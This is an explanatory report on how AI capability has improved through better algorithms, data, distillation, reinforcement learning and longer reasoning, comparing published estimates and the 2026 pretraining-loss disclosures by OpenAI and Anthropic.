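In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers synthetic text and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. His example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Few of the architectural changes tested so far come close to that gain in efficiency.

As with Microsoft's Phi models, part of this gain comes from not counting the larger model's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model's ability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best available teacher model. So it can explain the fast improvement of small models much better than progress at the frontier, although Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

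Ho concludes that data quality and scale both played an important part, though he isn't sure the numbers support either explanation. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. But models also improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than an architecture whose advantage depends on scale.

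Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is more sceptical about data. He looked at attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with modern text, which seem to show a 3- to 10-fold gain from data. He guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a 2- to 4-fold gain, and that the rest came from using text more sensibly. OpenAI probably went through its small dataset about ten times, while the modern versions were trained on a larger one once. Gundlach finds the data explanation more plausible for specialised benchmarks, such as those for advanced mathematics.

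Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures of progress. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure is based on the loss on standard Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training a model on exam questions does little to improve its predictions of newspaper text, but it can raise exam scores a great deal. Better data is therefore a strong explanation for the rapid rise in benchmark scores since 2023, but a weak one for the long decline in loss.

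### What the ablations left out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with no experience of training language models, tried to combine these findings. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, were worth perhaps 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. He treats four other kinds of progress separately:

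- techniques that let a model handle much longer texts, whose value he can't put a number on
- better use of the hardware, which has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than fully used
- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reinforcement learning that add new abilities and don't fit neatly into a measure of efficiency

Byrnes applied his account to nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes splits the fall into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't test whether the account is right.

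In the main reply, a commenter pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six innovations, while the field had produced more than forty. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models, use many that the ablations didn't cover, including finer-grained mixtures of experts, compressed memory for long texts and training the model to predict several tokens at once. The commenter estimated that one of them, a training procedure called Muon, gives about a 2-fold efficiency gain on its own. If a handful of such gains combined well, the 10-fold estimate would be too low.

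The commenter also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. DeepMind's Gopher family, from 2021, matched the scores of two public families from 2023 using about a tenth of the compute, and no published technique obviously explained the difference. Byrnes answered that DeepMind's data might explain it, since it included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the public families had. People outside DeepMind can't easily tell which of them is right.

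Gundlach replied that the newer techniques were outside the period he set out to explain, which ended in mid-2023. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that the 88% can't be applied to the models of 2025 and 2026. After the discussion, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5-fold to the current 10-fold.

### How fast is software progress?

The estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

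Gundlach obtained one of the lowest estimates from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on fixed text as quickly as possible. Progress in the contest was about 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. The contest rewards tricks that may work only at one model size, but each record is fully documented.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It places models on a common scale of capability, even if they took different tests, and combines that scale with estimates of training compute. The resulting gain is about 6-fold a year, but it ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models is used to relate compute to capability. Ho's own best guess for software progress, including all of post-training, is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to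 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from one day to the next.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of capability falls after the first model reaches it. For each of several benchmark scores, Scher found the later models that matched it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. The median rate was 16-fold a year and his weighted average was about 60-fold, but after taking other evidence into account he estimates 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

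| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Recipes and data together, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold, or 2.2-fold with data | Small models the size of GPT-2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Loss, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Loss, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Benchmark scores |
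| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10-fold | Includes post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a level already reached |

One critic objected that a few large, inefficient models were driving Scher's result. Developers of models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had apparently made up for weaker methods with a great deal of compute. If such a model is the first to reach some score, the next company to match it will seem to have made an enormous gain in efficiency, even if its methods were already better. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that fivefold gain in a month would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

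Scher repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that those two models explained the result. The broader worry remains, though. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, a strangely wide range for a single underlying process. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the analysis omits it because its compute is unknown. Newer models also do better partly because developers train them for the kinds of task in the benchmarks and let them reason for longer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

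The median is the better number to take from this work. Efficiency can also rise quickly among followers but much more slowly at the frontier, because followers can distil a leader's outputs and they already know that the goal is achievable.

### Why no single split exists

If the value of a method depends on the scale at which developers use it, there is no single way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer trained on 10²² FLOP, a million-fold increase in compute. According to the fitted curves for the two architectures, the switch raises efficiency about 15-fold at the smaller budget and about 3,200-fold at the larger one. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture's share of the total gain is 12% if the switch comes before the growth in compute and 37% if it comes afterwards. A Shapley decomposition averages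 the two to get about 25%, but this is only a convention for dividing the part of the gain that required both the transformer and the extra compute.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same modern design with mixtures of experts, so no one invents anything new along the way. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows as the models get larger, but it doesn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the gain from mixtures of experts is a constant 2-fold in this calculation.

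Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' fit contains this illusion. One of his readers disagreed because their data include many transformers of different dates and sizes. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress among them. That is right in principle, but compute increased so closely with date that the fit can't separate their effects with much confidence.

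A developer who never scaled up gained much less from the same decade of research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP improved only about 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. Forethought concludes that if governments capped the size of training runs, better methods would erode the cap more slowly than the usual figure of 3-fold a year implies, provided that future improvements resemble past ones.

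Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that limits on compute would make new methods harder to discover, because a method that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected to a similar argument, saying that the three largest advances in the study under discussion had all been developed at tiny scale first. The transformer's advantage was already clear in models of a few million parameters. Choosing among many promising ideas may be the harder problem. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and finding out which ones takes large experiments.

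## How much did reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

The studies of efficiency so far mostly concern pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Other leading developers released their own within months. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that at first cost very little by comparison.

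### Learning from checked answers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The model made 16 attempts at each of about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each attempt consisted of up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution of up to 2,048 tokens. A program checked the solution and scored the attempt.

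Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, roughly in proportion to these differences. The cycle then repeats with other problems, more than 7,000 times in the longest run. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, so it depends on pretraining.

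A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without being shown how. Attempts that split a problem into steps or check a calculation are more likely to reach the right answer, so training reinforces these habits and attempts tend to grow longer. Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong attempts because uncontrolled growth in length made training unstable.

Reinforcement learning added two ways to use more compute. A developer can run more attempts during training, and a user can let the finished model write for longer before it answers. Generating each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of model parameters, so an output 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much compute.

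### The same loss, a much higher score

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but very different abilities, most of the difference probably comes from the stages after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's models in this way after OpenAI published the models' losses. The table shows his figures from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), next to Epoch AI's own scores. Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

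| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so OpenAI may well have built them on the same pretrained model, yet o1 scores 15 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining, has the lowest loss of the four but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

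The 22 points include the effect of long answers, because Epoch AI's list scores o3 at its high-effort setting. OpenAI also had eleven months between the two releases to improve other parts of post-training. Still, OpenAI's work after pretraining raised the score about twice as much as its largest pretraining run of the period did.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in models that anyone can download. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on text too recent for any of them to have seen. He then fitted a linear formula to predict ECI score from loss and release date. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that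 pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. The results were similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

The release date in this formula stands for everything that changed over those 18 months except the loss, including distillation and training aimed at particular benchmarks, so it is only a rough measure of reinforcement learning. The rate is much slower than OpenAI's gain of 22 points in eleven months. One likely reason is that OpenAI's gain includes the switch from ordinary answers to reasoning, whereas all of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models.

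Models may also differ in how well they use extra tokens. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed this in a December 2026 note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, progress in using tokens could raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves.

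### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

If reasoning gave a one-off jump, it should show up in the record of the best models. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined four measures:

- ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems

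The team fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the results of models released in the next six months.

Progress sped up on the first three measures. Across them, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish a clean break.

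Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed much reinforcement learning at that kind of task. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

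The timing of the acceleration fits reinforcement learning only loosely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in ECI in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the one in METR's measure in October. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's best models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, possibly because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. But Anthropic had released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the company scaled up reinforcement learning well after first using it.

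### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. According to Epoch AI, the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million.

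Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with these techniques would match a model with GPT-4.5's $200 million of pretraining. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a much smaller saving would help explain how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

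OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but that would have been slow and expensive because a larger model takes more compute for every attempt, both in experiments and in the final run. It would also have needed good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

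GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of that goes on experiments.

The low cost of reinforcement learning was temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pretraining to the same size in eight months, and each further increase would add heavily to the total cost.

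### Scaling by another name?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats reinforcement learning as a continuation of scaling. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quotes him as writing that now and then "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit". This description fits the later reasoning models better than the first ones. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so the gain came mainly from a new method. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

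Khatri and colleagues asked whether such spending gives predictable returns, as it does in pretraining. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and fitted this curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts the model gets right on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and R₀ is that share at the start. C is the reinforcement learning compute, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model achieves 90% of that gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

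Unlike in pretraining, where each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the remaining loss, a further tenfold increase here can bring almost no improvement. This is partly because a share of right answers can't exceed 100%. The team also held the model and the training problems fixed, so more compute meant going through the same problems again. A developer who adds harder problems may be able to raise the ceiling.

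The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's results followed it closely. Most of the techniques they tried changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but left the ceiling about the same. One exception was calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison because it removed small mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that learns from them. Allowing longer attempts also raised the ceiling, although the model improved more slowly at first.

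A larger model also helped. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore seem to complement each other, and a developer who can afford both has reason to scale both.

These forecasts extended only two to three times beyond the data, while developers have used pretraining scaling laws to plan runs a thousand times larger than their experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar curves and found them reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute. Elsewhere, reliability depended on which problems the model was trained on and which subject it was tested on.

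The best method can also change with the amount of compute available. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common algorithms, GRPO and PPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, as in the example of 16 attempts, while PPO trains an additional network to predict the score. The additional network was worth training when compute was scarce. When compute was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO's performance using less of it.

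### New abilities or better odds?

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts already has the ability in some sense. Reinforcement learning might only make success more likely, which would save inference compute without extending what the model can do.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Before and after training, they measured each model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt and its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result was a higher single-attempt score and a lower 1,024-attempt score, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the models had become more reliable but succeeded on a narrower range of problems.

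On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised its single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies aren't necessarily new, since some might have appeared in a larger sample of the original model's answers.

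A better chance of getting the right answer in one try matters a great deal in practice, because few users can generate a thousand answers and pick out the right one, and a task with many steps fails if any essential step does. But these results suggest that reinforcement learning at this scale relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. They come from 200 rounds of training on fairly small models, which is much less training than frontier developers use.

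### The price of a longer answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on using extra computation for every answer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) first compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With answers of equal length, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using answers about 30 times as long, although the training made those long answers useful.

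Ord then compared how much extra inference and extra reinforcement learning raise scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more of it. The training curves for o1 and o3 together show a roughly similar trend, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

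This was still good value while reinforcement learning cost little compared with pretraining. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost. Ord estimates that this gives the same benefit as making every answer three times as long. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, which xAI's chart suggests happened with Grok 4, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, or 5.5 times as much. Ord concluded in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which the cheap gains would be over.

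He also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This figure is much less reliable because it combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with older estimates of how inference compares with training, one of them from board games.

The compute used for longer answers grows with use. Pretraining takes about three times as much compute per token as answering, so the two totals are equal once the model has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, the model reaches that point after one-thirtieth as many answers.

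Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making long answers useful, but disputes how long those answers stay expensive. Once a frontier model has produced good reasoning, a developer can distil it into a smaller, cheaper model by using it as training data. Developers can also teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Its tokens cost more, but the total price fell about threefold in eight months.

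Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years. That helps people who are content with last year's level of ability, but anyone who wants the best current model still pays for long answers. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and may look better on benchmarks than they are.

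Cheng and colleagues found some evidence on that risk when they trained the same Qwen and Gemma models on 40,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on many others, and Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Training on another model's solutions can transfer reasoning, but it works better between related models and can damage other abilities.

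Ord's slopes are also uncertain, according to the reply, because they come from a few points on OpenAI's charts and may reflect early, inefficient methods. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with an older one, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. If frontier developers have made similar improvements, the 10,000-fold figure is too pessimistic for current models. The companies publish too little about their reinforcement learning for outsiders to check whether they have.

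## Did the faster progress of 2026 need larger training runs?

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. OpenAI's loss had begun to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Anthropic said soon afterwards that most of its own 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below even the low estimate for GPT-4.5. This is some evidence against the obvious explanation for OpenAI's faster progress, that it had gone back to making its training runs much larger.

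### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses that figure for the past but projects growth closer to 3.5-fold a year in future. Spending on training rises about 2.6-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations as the year before, which together give 3.5-fold growth. The rest of the past growth came from longer runs. Developers have less reason to keep lengthening runs when methods improve quickly, because a run doesn't benefit from discoveries made after it starts.

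In May 2025 the two largest known pretraining runs were those of GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, and Grok 3 was roughly on the 4.5-fold trend. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, the 4.5-fold trend would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and the slower pace would reach about 2 × 10²⁷.

### Under 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's figure comes from an early December 2026 post on X by Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and chief architect. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. That limit is about five times GPT-4's compute, and a twentieth to a fiftieth of the compute the two trends imply for the largest runs.

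The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a follow-up on X reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). This matters because reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of training by then. Redwood Research had guessed that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 alone took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and those may be the important models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the statement covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If so, Anthropic's strongest models from the spring of 2026 onwards were mostly above the line.

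The compute figure for a single training run also leaves out the compute used for experiments and for other models that supply training text. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from a larger Mythos model. If so, some of Opus 4.8's capability came from the compute used to train that larger model.

| Model | Training compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Calculated from the size and amount of text OpenAI disclosed |
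| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimated from chips and training time |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Nesov's guess |

The guesses are unreliable. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is at least three times too high if the statement covers them. He had assumed that the training used a less precise number format, in which chips perform operations faster. There is no comparable disclosure for checking guesses about OpenAI's 2026 models.

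Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve, also explained the low figure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability, so total training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it made no effort to slow its research. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

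### What the two companies measured

OpenAI's record covers 13 base models, which are models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. Pachocki reports their loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly changed for years. The base models behind GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, and Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of 0.876.

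Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. These scores mean that GPT-6.2 Astra typically gave the correct next token a probability of 47% and the unreleased model 48%, up from about 40% for GPT-4o.

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record and estimated from the data where the lines meet. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a ratio of 7.1. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so it didn't cause the bend. The ratio is still uncertain because so few models come after the bend. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

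Anthropic's loss curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and falls to 0.295 with Claude 3 Opus a year later. These values aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. The table gives later points from 机器之心, with AECI scores.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
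| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

This curve steepens less in 2026 than 机器之心 suggests when it describes a sharp downward turn. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. It fell only slightly faster, by about 0.022 a year, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI dates to 9 November. (机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September in one place, which would make the rate about 0.031.) The rate doubles, to about 0.043 a year, only if the unreleased model is the endpoint. That comparison somewhat overstates the recent speed-up, because the older points are released models and the public would normally see such a model later.

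Opus 5.5 had a lower loss and a higher AECI score than Fable 5.1, which was released a month earlier, even though the Opus models are smaller than the Fable models. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 with better methods or data, or for much longer relative to its size. Nesov thinks better methods are the more likely explanation, and estimates that the newest ones are equivalent to about a 3-fold increase in compute.

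### Why a scaling law would not predict the bend

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a power law relating loss to compute. Under this kind of law, if compute grows by a constant factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year because there is less left to remove.

The same reasoning applies to effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. To make the loss fall seven times faster, a developer needs at least seven times as many doublings of effective compute in a year. A company that had been doubling it annually would have to increase it 128-fold in a year. One that had been tripling it would have to increase it more than 2,000-fold, far beyond any estimate of progress in methods or spending.

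Before 2026, though, OpenAI's pretraining can't have been improving at anything like the 3-fold yearly pace that Ho and colleagues estimated. On DeepMind's curve for general text, a 3-fold gain in effective compute removes about 15% of the distance to the floor. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, but it must be lower than 0.732, the best result so far. If it is 0.5, a model at 0.90 should improve by 0.06 in a year at that pace from better methods alone. Even with a floor of 0.7, it should improve by 0.03 in the first year. The actual improvement was 0.022. The slow progress before 2026 therefore needs explaining as much as the faster progress of 2026, and the sevenfold ratio between the two rates is large partly because the first was so low.

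### A backlog of research and a late scale-up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both periods. In this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding better methods, but the company could not use them in a much larger successful run. Once it solved its training problems, it applied two years of research at once and had far more computing power available than its last models had used.

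The timing is consistent with larger training runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw estimates that another five or six months passed before the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time for at least one further increase in scale. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

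A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in loss the backlog could explain. The loss fell by 0.141, from 0.902 for the model behind o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Methods that improve 3-fold a year give a 9-fold gain over two years. The table again uses the rate of improvement from DeepMind's curve, and it shows results for several floors.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed for the whole fall | Fall from a 9-fold gain in methods |
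|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 6-fold | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 18-fold | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 66-fold | 0.08 |

With a low floor, two years of accumulated research could account for the entire fall, and OpenAI would not have needed larger runs. With a floor of 0.5, it would also have needed to double its compute, and with 0.6, it would have needed about seven times as much. Code could follow a different curve from general text, so these numbers only show that the fall in loss could have happened with no increase in compute, a large one, or anything in between.

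The break also looks less strange over a longer period. Between GPT-4o, in May 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year. That is close to the 0.06 a year that better methods alone should have produced with a floor of 0.5.

Nesov thinks both companies now keep pretraining the same model and release successive versions of it. Fable 5.2, for instance, may be Fable 5 with more pretraining. Part of the fall in loss would then come from additional pretraining compute, even without a new, larger model.

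### Did AI speed up the research?

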